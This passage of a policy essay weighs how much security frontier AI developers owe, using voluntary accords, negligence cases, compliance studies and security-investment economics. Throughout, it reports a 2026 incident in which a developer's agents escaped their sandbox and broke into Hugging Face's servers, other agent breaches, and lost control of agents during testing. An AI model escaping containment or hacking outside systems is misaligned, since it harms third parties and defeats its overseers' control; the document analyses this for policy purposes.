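Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as the National Law Review points out, it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The signatories did not say who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and they did not promise to publish the results. They did accept that turning the four steps into law over time might make sense.

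The accord addresses the July attack fairly directly, since models that hack into outside systems are one of the dangers it names. It does much less to prevent theft. None of its four layers mentions protecting model weights, so the developer where 300 people can copy the weights could set up all four without changing anyone's access.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France brought together governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to maintain a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents. The Paris text is stronger than the American one in one respect, because it commits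 signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this has no effect where no such standard exists.

The list of signatories published with Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, while press reports counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta were missing from both counts, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

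The accord carries no sanctions, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomes it, raises the possibility that judges will come to treat it as legal custom. It could then bind developers that never signed it. That depends on how much weight a court gives to common industry practice.

### The T.J. Hooper and the limits of custom

The leading American case on how much weight common practice carries involved two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast weather reports that would have led a prudent master to seek shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners could point out that coastal carriers did not generally supply radios to their tugs.

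In 1932 a federal appeals court ruled against a tug company whose boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand accepted that only one line supplied radios as a matter of course, and that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do. But he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, worked reasonably well and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

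Common practice is therefore evidence of due care, but a court can find it insufficient. The ruling is less radical than its reputation suggests. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on such tugs because crews brought their own, and by that finding the owners had fallen below custom too. In some fields American courts have deferred to custom much more, and they traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do.

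OpenAI publicly replied to California that every major lab has identified the same challenge. Hand's ruling limits this kind of argument, but it still deserves some weight. Common practice reflects what many people have learned from trying things and seeing what fails, experience that a judge hearing one case lacks. It shows that a precaution is feasible and affordable. It also gives companies fair warning, since they can find out what their peers do more easily than they can predict what a court will think reasonable. And a ruling against a universal practice affects the whole industry, with consequences that a single lawsuit cannot explore.

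These arguments are strongest where many firms have tried different methods for a long time and their customers bear the losses. The tug trade came closer to these conditions than AI does. A cargo owner who disliked one line's equipment could in principle hire another line, so the trade's habits reflected some bargaining over safety. Hugging Face had no such choice about how OpenAI ran its tests.

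Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, and they copy one another, so five similar frameworks may be one company's idea that four others borrowed. The companies share incentives too. Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, putting any company that paid for it behind the others. If he is even roughly right, the industry lacks such security because of competition, and its absence is weak evidence of whether the protection is worth having.

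Secrecy is the most awkward problem in establishing custom, because outsiders mostly see what companies promise rather than what they do. A court could compel the company it is judging to produce its records, but it would have a harder time learning how rivals protect their model weights. Written standards from a body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would give the court something firmer to consult.

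Common practice is therefore much better evidence that a control is practical than that it is impractical. If one developer adopts a control and stays competitive, as the single tug line did with its radios, its rivals can hardly call the control impossible. Anthropic's restricted clusters may become a similar example. If no developer has adopted a control, it may not work, it may cost too much, or nobody may have wanted to go first.

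Hand's reasoning also depended on the radio being available. It fits the ordinary failures of July 2026 well, since separate, short-lived credentials are cheap and have long been available. It would also apply to the developer with 300 copyists, even though its rivals are just as lax, because limiting access requires no new technology. It would be weaker against a company that cannot keep out a leading state's hackers. Ladish, citing RAND's research, says that some of the technology for that could take five years to develop, and under Hand's reasoning a court could not fault a company for lacking technology that does not yet exist.

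## The argument that meeting the minimums is not enough

Judge Hand ruled that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. The broader argument is that a frontier developer can obey the law, match its rivals and still do too little on security. This argument has four premises.

1. Laws and customs answer the threats their makers had in view, and AI threats change faster.
2. A developer bears only part of the loss from a breach.
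3. Passing a compliance check shows that the listed controls exist, not that a capable attacker would fail.
4. Some losses are permanent, because nobody can recall copied model weights.

Therefore a developer can meet both minimums and leave other people exposed to a risk worth reducing.

A gap opens between the minimums and adequate protection because rules change slowly. The company may not close it unprompted because others share the losses from a breach, and outsiders may not notice it because checks are weak. Closing the gap after a breach can be too late, since some losses are permanent.

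### Rules written for earlier threats

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI threats develop faster than the rules. California's SB 53, written for frontier developers, was already in force, but it did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues from the incident that developers need stronger duties to share information.

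Older laws fit no better. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986 and requires intent. A legal adviser writes in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. European law has a wider reporting duty, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes serious limits to it. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it told EU regulators about its agent's breach of an Australian health website in June. Uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this.

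Industry custom had a similar gap. When companies specified in their frameworks whom their security should stop, they mostly named thieves and spies, but the attackers in July were a company's own agents.

Legislators know they cannot foresee every threat, so they use words like "reasonable" and "unfair" whose meaning changes as knowledge grows. According to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, AI-driven attacks are already changing what "reasonable security" means. The analysis cites an attack that a lone criminal with AI tools completed in under 72 hours and that would once have taken weeks. If attackers move that fast, a company that takes a month to install an urgent software fix may be negligent today without any new legislation, even if the same delay was careful two years ago.

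California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests how far laws that were not written for AI can apply to it. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The attorney general's office also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If a court agrees, it will be harder to claim that the threat was too new for existing law to cover.

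Governments can also quickly extend existing powers to new uses. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, considers these controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems.

So the premise is too strong, because older laws can apply to new threats. But they usually do so after the harm, and they give developers little advance guidance. No court has ruled on California's claims. The state asks for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state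 also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost OpenAI far more. Still, a developer planning its security budget in 2025 could hardly have worked out what this law would require.

### Losses that fall on other people

Late in 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. The company had reported $248 million in costs by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. Banks also had to replace cards, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that Target expected them to sue to recover the cost. A lawsuit can make the company that caused a loss cover some of it, but only if the victims can identify the company, prove the connection and afford the case.

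More generally, *Cybersecurity*, by the French data protection regulator CNIL, argues that companies mostly ignore losses to outsiders when they set security budgets, and therefore spend too little unless the law makes them spend more. CNIL enforces such a law, so it has an interest in finding that the law does good, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. One remedy it describes is making companies disclose serious breaches so that unhappy customers can leave, but that would not have helped Hugging Face, which was an outsider to the test.

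However, developers have strong reasons of their own to protect themselves. The weights of a leading model are among the most valuable trade secrets a company can own, and their theft would help rivals and alarm customers and investors. A developer may therefore spend heavily on security without considering the public.

These motives work better against theft than against escape. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its own property. When its agents break into someone else's servers, the owner of those servers is harmed first, and the developer suffers only through publicity, lawsuits and lost business. Even for theft, the developer is motivated only by its own loss. The hypothetical developer with 300 copyists would bear only one-eleventh of the total.

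Share prices are also a weaker motive for good security than they appear. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* reports that when companies had to disclose more about how they manage cybersecurity, share prices did not respond systematically, analysts did not discuss security more, and investors gave annual reports no more attention. The study did not cover news of breaches, and a severe breach could still affect a share price. But if investors do not reward good security before a breach, the share price gives managers little reason to pay for it until one happens.

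### What a passed check proves

In September 2013, Target was certified under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on merchants. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which its staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, reports that attackers had entered Target's network by 12 November, using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November their malware was on most of the company's cash registers. Target's detection software raised urgent alerts, but the security team did not act on them, and the company learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

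A version of the malware used against Target cost between $1,800 and $2,300 on criminal forums, so the attack did not require a foreign intelligence service. Days after the breach became public, Target hired testers from Verizon, who found that nothing stopped an intruder on the network from reaching every cash register in every store, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

One detail in the Senate report suggests a problem with the card standard itself, even if, as a defender could argue, Target had stopped complying by November or its assessor had made a mistake. The standard required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, from anyone who connected remotely to a payment network. The contractor probably used a billing system that was not technically part of that network, so the rule may not have applied to the connection that the thieves used.

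*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) audited three American standards line by line, covering payment cards, federal tax data and the electric grid. Six researchers assumed that an organisation followed every line perfectly, looked for what could still go wrong, and found 148 security concerns. They showed 49 of these, chosen to favour the most serious, to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, although the bodies that write such guidance say not to.

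The validation was limited, since only one expert reviewed the concerns about the payment card standard and only one reviewed those about the grid standard. The study also counted weaknesses in the rules, not breaches. It supports the modest claim that an organization can get a perfect compliance score and still have serious security problems.

A certificate may not even prove that the listed controls exist. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and hired six commercial scanning services to check it. All six certified the shop while major flaws remained. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They did not test the on-site audits that the largest merchants undergo, which may be better,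 but most merchants face only remote scans and self-assessment.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 American hospitals to estimate how compliance and breaches affect each other. They found that compliance had no effect on security in hospitals with mature security operations. The study relied on hospitals' own perceptions of their compliance, and hospitals are not AI laboratories. Still, a frontier developer with a large security team probably resembles the mature hospitals more than the others.

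### Evidence that baseline controls work

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is the best evidence for the view that meeting the minimums is enough. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks, and it sets requirements in five technical areas. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and the certifying body verifies the assessment. A higher certificate adds independent tests.

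The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), produced for Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, cites 2022 insurance data suggesting that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said the government could now prove the scheme's effect.

The figures are large, but they do not prove that certification itself makes organisations more secure, because organisations choose whether to seek a certificate and the careful ones may be more likely to do so. Fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Certified organisations surveyed for the evaluation thought they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluation warned that such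 organisations may be more inclined to be secure in the first place.

This could distort the result considerably. Suppose that careful organisations make an insurance claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%, and that the certificate has no effect. If every certified organisation is careful and 95% of the uncertified ones are careless, the uncertified will claim in 4.8% of years, and the certificate will appear to cut claims by 79%.

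This example probably exaggerates the problem. About 35% of certified organisations in the survey first sought the certificate mainly because a government contract required it, so not all of them were acting out of caution. A 2015 technical test, also cited in the evaluation, found that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses it examined. The scheme most likely prevents many ordinary attacks, though perhaps far fewer than the headline figures imply. The minister went further than the evidence when she said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers are known to have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Only 8% of certified organisations in the survey had noticed a reduction, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

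None of this contradicts the premise about capable attackers. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop often unskilled attackers who use widely available tools, and it seems to work against them. A spy service or an AI agent that finds unknown flaws is more capable. Meeting a minimum could be the best investment available to a developer with poor basic security, but it is not a good reason to assume that the developer is safe from these more capable attackers.

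### A 2025 attempt to score AI guidance

No certificate for AI security has the standing of the card standard. Elad Schulman makes this point in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, though he has an obvious interest in it because he runs a company that sells AI security. The closest thing to a study of compliance in AI is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which adapted the method of Stevens and colleagues to three pieces of voluntary guidance: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency; the AI and data protection toolkit from Britain's privacy regulator; and ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI.

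Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded every recommendation that could compromise security if followed as written. They rated each concern for likelihood and severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, and a reviewed concern stayed on the list if at least three of them accepted it. The final list has 136 concerns. The main result is a "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage" for each document, which the study presents as the share of high-risk problems that the guidance leaves unaddressed.

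| Guidance | Concerns found | Rated high or extremely high | Share by these counts | Share the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The study's percentages do not match its own counts. By those counts, the three documents are almost identical, and the British toolkit no longer looks worst. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56%.

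Better arithmetic would not fix the measure. The formula divides the number of concerns that the researchers rated as serious by the total number they found, so it measures how serious they judged those concerns to be, not how many dangers the guidance handles well. A document with a single flaw would score 100% if they rated that flaw as serious. The study also has no data on breaches, so it cannot show whether organisations following any of the three documents suffer more or fewer attacks.

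The choice of documents is also open to criticism. Two of the three exist to protect privacy and promote trustworthy AI, and none is a security standard. The researchers acknowledge this and say they are criticising organisations that treat such guidance as a security standard. Several of the real incidents they describe, such as the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, did not involve AI.

The five researchers' close reading is more useful than their scores. They agreed closely about where the problems lay, and their examples are convincing. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the British toolkit asks for "appropriate" technical measures. Two companies could follow the same wording and end up with very different protection. The word "adequate" in the EU AI Act has the same weakness, although a regulator can at least enforce it.

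### Losses that nobody can undo

Stolen card numbers lose their value quickly because banks cancel them. The criminals who sold the cards stolen from Target charged more for new batches than for old ones, and one seller promised refunds for cards that banks had already cancelled. Nobody can cancel stolen model weights, so they lose value only when better models become easy to get.

The most serious objection to the premise about permanent losses is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, may soon match a stolen one. They trail the best closed models by months rather than years. If the gap is six months, a thief who steals the newest model gains roughly a six-month head start. After that, anyone can get a similar model, also without the owner's filters, so the theft makes the danger arrive sooner but doesn't create it. The EU's Code of Practice already makes an exception along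 these lines.

Protecting older models is less valuable for this reason, and a sensible standard would relax as open models catch up, but the objection is weaker for the newest models. Before a dangerous ability becomes common, defenders have months to use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, as Anthropic did in its internal systems. A thief with the same model could attack during those months. Six months is a long time for an attacker, since OpenAI's agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in hours.

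Lawfare reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the American government's request, which suggests that the government also sees value in a lead of a few months. That lead is an average across many abilities, so a developer of open models could fall further behind in a particular dangerous one. The developer could also hold back a model that has that ability.

Open models do not limit some other losses. A rival that steals research methods can use them to build its next model as well as to copy the current one. If an agent has read a customer's private data, the customer cannot undo the disclosure to the agent's operator.

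### Objections to raising the bar

Even if all four premises hold, a stricter standard could do more harm than good.

Security takes money and people away from other work. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned 10% of its staff to compliance alone, and Ladish guesses that SL5 would take a far larger share of an AI company's resources. Stricter security also takes time, as Anthropic's six-week delay illustrates. The argument's conclusion covers only risks worth reducing, so it does not support a standard whose burden outweighs the harm it prevents. The objection is therefore about how strict the standard should be, and it is a good reason to reject the assumption that stricter is always better.

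The cost also falls more heavily on smaller developers. A control that costs $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. Large companies can afford to comply, but smaller ones may drop out, and having fewer competitors may reduce the pressure to behave well. The large companies will probably help write the rules too. In its reply to California's lawsuit, reported by CBS News, OpenAI offered to work with the attorney general on practical safety standards for the whole industry.

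OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make a related argument against concentrating power over AI. They say the safer future is one in which many people can use AI and society learns to withstand its effects, as it did with cars through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. They have a commercial interest in wide use, but their worry about concentrated power is reasonable. Their comparison also supports government requirements, since seat belts became universal largely because governments mandated them.

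The objection that strict standards entrench large companies is weaker for frontier developers than for most industries. Training a leading model already costs far more than most companies can raise. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This concentration arose without strict security rules. A standard can also apply only above a certain level of capability, as the state laws and the EU Act roughly do with their computing-power thresholds. The risk of entrenchment grows if legislators set the threshold too low or never raise it, because ordinary companies would then bear the cost of rules designed for a handful of laboratories.

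The objection that standards give false comfort is harder to answer. Target's finance chief cited the company's certificate to the Senate as evidence that it had taken security seriously. A more demanding standard could reassure people even more, and mislead them more if its checks were weak. But confidence does not depend on holding a certificate. In the British survey, organisations that had never held one were about as confident in their understanding of security as those that had, which the evaluators attributed partly to overconfidence. The remedy is to check that controls exist and also test whether attacks succeed, although even good tests have statistical limits.

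### The form that survives

The argument would be wrong if taken to mean that compliance is worthless or that every developer who meets only the minimums is negligent. Baseline controls probably stop many ordinary attacks, older laws can apply to new conduct, and companies have their own reasons to protect their model weights. The argument also does not justify the strictest possible standard.

The claim that survives the objections is that a developer can satisfy the law and match its peers while exposing strangers to a danger it could reduce at a cost below the expected harm. The example of the 300 copyists shows that the minimums allow this. The objections narrow the gap between the minimums and adequate security but don't close it, partly because they fail in different places. A court can extend an old law to a new harm, but only after the weights have been stolen. Fear of theft gives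 a company good reason to protect its own property, but less reason to keep its agents off other people's servers.

The argument is therefore strongest for containment, where the first victims are outsiders, and for preventing theft of the newest models, where a thief's head start is worth most. The argument about theft weakens as open models catch up, and it hardly applies to an old model that anyone can match with a free download.

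## Optimal security as an economic standard

If a developer should reduce a danger whenever doing so costs less than the expected harm, it should also stop when the cost becomes higher. Past that point, another dollar might still make the system slightly safer, but it would prevent less than a dollar of loss and could be better spent elsewhere. At the extreme, security destroys the value of what it protects. A computer encased in concrete thirty feet underground is safe from thieves, but its owner can't use it. The example comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which introduced the standard model for working out when to stop spending.

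### The Gordon–Loeb model

In the model, a company decides how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list or a file of model weights. The decision depends on four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing extra.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.
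- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Without extra spending, the company expects to lose vL. After spending z, it expects to lose S(z, v)L, so its net benefit is vL − S(z, v)L − z. The optimal z maximizes this benefit.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the previous dollar did, and that no finite sum reduces the chance to zero. The company should therefore spend until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Some risk remains at that point, and the company always spends less than vL, its expected loss without the added security, because security cannot save more than that.

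They then solved the problem for two families of S:

- S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys and β is at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), where information that is already very exposed costs a great deal to protect

For both families, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. In the first family with β = 1, the limit is 25%.

In the second family, it can be best to spend nothing on information that is either nearly safe or nearly impossible to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001 per dollar, extra security pays only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of news that a company wants to sell a division, which is nearly impossible to protect because too many people could leak it. Some of a laboratory's research know-how may be similar, unlike a file of weights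 stored in a few known places.

The well-known 37% limit is not a general law. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that meet all of the model's conditions but for which the optimal spending is almost 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the figure approaches 100%. These functions describe threats that a large enough budget would eliminate or nearly eliminate. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge separately proved that the 37% (1/e) limit holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that each further million dollars removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the million before it.

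Security controls that only work as a set can break this condition. Encrypting nine of ten copies of the weights does little against a thief who can find the tenth, so the money spent encrypting the last copy may remove most of the risk. An AI developer therefore shouldn't treat 37% as a ceiling on its security budget.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone will certainly try to steal a developer's weights, and that the attempt has a 40% chance of success if the developer spends nothing extra on security. The theft would cost the developer $1 billion and cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $25 billion. If the developer spends an extra z, the chance of success falls to S = v/(αz + 1), where v is the initial 40% and α = 0.1 per $1 million. The first $10 million then halves the risk to 20%, and the next $10 million only cuts it to about 13%. The best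 spending is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, where L is the loss being counted.

| Extra spending | Remaining risk of theft | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $400 million | $10 billion |
| $53 million | 6.3% | $116 million | $1.63 billion |
| $306 million | 1.3% | $319 million | $0.62 billion |
| $612 million | 0.6% | $618 million | $0.77 billion |

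Both cost columns include the spending itself. A developer that counts only its own losses should spend $53 million, the private optimum. The social optimum, which counts everyone's losses, is $306 million. Spending that amount instead would make the developer about $200 million worse off and everyone together about $1 billion better off. Doubling the $306 million would halve the remaining risk but cost about $150 million more than it saved.

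Counting everyone's losses makes the total 25 times larger, but optimal spending rises less than sixfold because the formula takes a square root. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for companies that deploy AI, and finds that a company whose potential losses are small enough should spend nothing on AI-specific defence.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Starting from the $306 million case, this table changes one input at a time.

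| Changed input | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of $5 billion | $131 million | 2.8% |
| Total loss of $100 billion | $622 million | 0.6% |
| Starting vulnerability of 10% | $148 million | 0.6% |
| Security ten times as productive (α = 1) | $99 million | 0.4% |
| Security a tenth as productive (α = 0.01) | $900 million | 4.0% |

In the last row, the developer spends about three times as much as in the original case and still faces about three times the risk. So the size of a company's security budget does not by itself prove that the company is secure or careless.

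In practice, security often has large fixed costs, such as a new building or a separate computing cluster, and these widen the gap between private and social interests. In the example, the developer itself gains at most about $284 million from security. If the protection also had a fixed cost of $300 million, a developer that counted only its own losses would buy none of it and accept a 40% risk. Society as a whole would still gain more than $9 billion if the developer bought the protection.

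### Losses that the company leaves out

The US Council of Economic Advisers, like the French regulator CNIL, holds in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies can spend too little on security when losses fall on outsiders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) traces one version of this problem, which arises when companies share networks or suppliers, to Kunreuther and Heal (2003). They called it interdependent security, in which a poorly protected company raises the risk to the others, so companies that decide separately spend too little in total.

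Companies can also spend too much on security. If a thief picks the easiest target, one company's stronger locks may only send the thief next door, and each company may then spend more just to be harder to rob than its neighbour.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday AI failures, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, using a cost formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. In the paper's setup, one provider sells an AI model to several companies. The provider may invest too little in safety because the fees it can negotiate do not fully repay it for the benefit to others, while the companies, which compete with one another, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A mandatory minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The analysis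 is theoretical and excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports considering who bears which losses better than it supports any particular level of security.

### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a similar test. In January 1944 six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted the lines of one of them, the *Anna C*. She struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

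The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), reached Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, who had written the *T.J. Hooper* ruling on industry custom. He wrote that a barge owner's duty to guard against injuries depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who fails to take those precautions is liable if B is less than P times L. The court therefore held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and it cut the owner's compensation for the sinking by a third.

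Suppose a court applied the Hand formula to the developer whose 300 employees can copy the weights of its best model. B is $5 million a year. P times L is $22 million if it includes everyone's losses, which makes the developer negligent, but only $2 million if it includes just the developer's own losses, which does not. Outsiders' losses should be included because Hand's duty concerned the danger a loose barge poses "to those about her".

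Hand's formula is used to judge one precaution at a time, while Gordon and Loeb's model is used to choose a total budget. Both lead to the social optimum if a developer tests each further precaution in turn and counts everyone's losses. Hand put no numbers into his formula and offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer. Courts can often tell that a precaution cost little relative to the danger without estimating either very precisely.

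### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law requires more than break-even spending. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contrasts this rule with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

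The courts have not defined "grossly", and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors expected spending of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high ones. With a factor of two, the developer with 300 copyists would have to spend up to $44 million a year to remove its $22 million expected loss, and with a factor of ten, up to $220 million.

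In the worked example, applying a factor of ten to each extra dollar raises optimal spending from $306 million to $990 million and cuts the risk of theft from 1.3% to 0.4%. Society's expected total cost rises to about $1.09 billion, so the extra caution costs $470 million more than the minimum.

ALARP treats companies in ways that matter for AI:

- A company cannot plead poverty, because HSE ignores its size and finances when it judges whether a measure costs too much.
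- If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.
- A strict practice that a few employers adopt voluntarily does not become compulsory for the rest until HSE recognises it as good practice, so Anthropic's restricted clusters would not automatically set the standard for its rivals.
- A practice that the whole industry follows may still fall short.

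The gross disproportion test has critics. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the safety professionals' magazine SHP Online, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act to which HSE applies it. The magazine also reports that a senior judge, Lord Mance, criticised the test in a later case, *Baker*. The 1974 Act concerns health, safety and welfare, so it wouldn't cover a purely commercial loss from stolen weights. But the test's bias towards safety makes sense for AI dangers that could injure people, especially when nobody can reliably estimate a precaution's benefits.

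### Unknown probabilities and catastrophic losses

All of these rules depend on the probability of a breach and the loss it would cause, and both are uncertain for frontier AI. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure gives either the chance of an attack or the chance that it succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can derive a frequency from past cases. It adds that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Insurers may eventually help by putting a price on the risk.

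The size of the loss is just as unclear, and it could rise or fall as the technology changes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage and intensify a race. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if running future models at scale costs far more than training them, a thief gains less from stealing one.

The usual response is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating with different inputs to see whether the decision changes. HSE particularly expects it from companies that use cost-benefit analysis to argue that further measures are unnecessary. In the worked example, if the true loss were $100 billion and a developer spent the $306 million that suits a $25 billion loss, the total expected cost would be about 25% higher than necessary. The excess would be about the same if the true loss were a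 quarter of the estimate. A developer that ignores outsiders' losses raises the total by more than 160%. These figures hold only for the example's formula, but they suggest that leaving out those losses can be a worse mistake than valuing them imprecisely.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophes, along with national and public assets, because their model assumes a company that is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Few people would be indifferent if the gamble could end in disaster. Suppose that one in a thousand thefts in the worked example led to a further $10 trillion in damage. The best spending would rise from $306 million to about $364 million, or to about $697 million if the figure were one in a hundred. Developers currently have no evidence to show which of these two figures is closer to the truth. A company also cannot lose more than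 it owns, so damage on this scale barely affects its private calculation.

Gordon and Loeb say that the more a company dislikes risk, the more it should spend on security. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. It also argues that demanding more as risks grow partly makes up for imprecise estimates. These are reasonable ways to lean towards caution, but they don't determine how cautious to be. If a theft could lead to deaths on a huge scale, the right level of security depends largely on how much weight one chooses to give that possibility.

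### Attackers who adapt

Gordon and Loeb's model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, however well the company protects itself. Real attackers can give up or try something else when the target becomes too hard. Willemson noticed that the model leaves out security that raises the attacker's costs.

Deterrence can change the optimal budget a lot. If the thief in the worked example values the weights at $500 million and an attempt costs $20 million, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 4%. At the private optimum of $53 million, the chance is 6.3%, so the thief attacks. If the developer spends slightly more than $90 million, the chance falls below 4% and the thief doesn't attack. The developer then pays about $90 million in total, instead of an expected $116 million in spending and losses, so deterrence is cheaper even for a developer that counts only its own losses.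 Deterring the thief also protects everyone else, so the $306 million budget would be wasteful. But if the thief is a state that values the weights at $2 billion, the developer would have to spend about $390 million to push the risk below 1%. A self-interested developer would spend $53 million and accept the risk of theft.

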